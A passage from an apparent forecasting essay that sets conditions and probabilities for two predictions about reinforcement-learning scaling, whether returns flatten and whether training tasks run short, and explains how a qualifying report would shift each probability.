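| Excluding conditions | A change of harness or token limit; faults in more than 5% of the test problems; a collapse or restart during the run; fewer than half of the training tasks still producing both successes and failures | A gain of more than 1 point over the model's last doubling of RL compute; a change of token limit; new tasks that closely resemble the test problems |
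| If no report qualifies | No result | No result |
| Chance of meeting the threshold if the explanation is true | 60% | 70% |
| Chance if it is false | 15% | 20% |

The $10 million minimum in the flattening forecast excludes small runs, which can level off at compute budgets far smaller than a leading developer would use. A run ten times longer than Xiaomi's for its Pro model would qualify. The condition on training tasks rules out runs that stalled because the model had already mastered its problems. Restarts matter because, according to Redwood Research, companies get only one or a few attempts at their largest runs and often make mistakes in them. A result that met the threshold would raise a 20% probability of flattening to 50%, and one that missed it would lower that probability to 11%. Either result would cover only one developer's recipe.

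The task-shortage forecast is about a more tightly controlled version of the test that Zeng and colleagues ran on a stalled model. One team does both runs with the same amount of compute, and the test covers only skills that both sets of tasks train. A result that meets the threshold would raise the probability of a task shortage from 30% to 60%, and one that misses it would lower the probability to 14%. An open-model team could do this experiment for far less than the cost of a frontier run, so if no qualifying report appears by the deadline, the reason would probably be a lack of interest rather than a lack of money.
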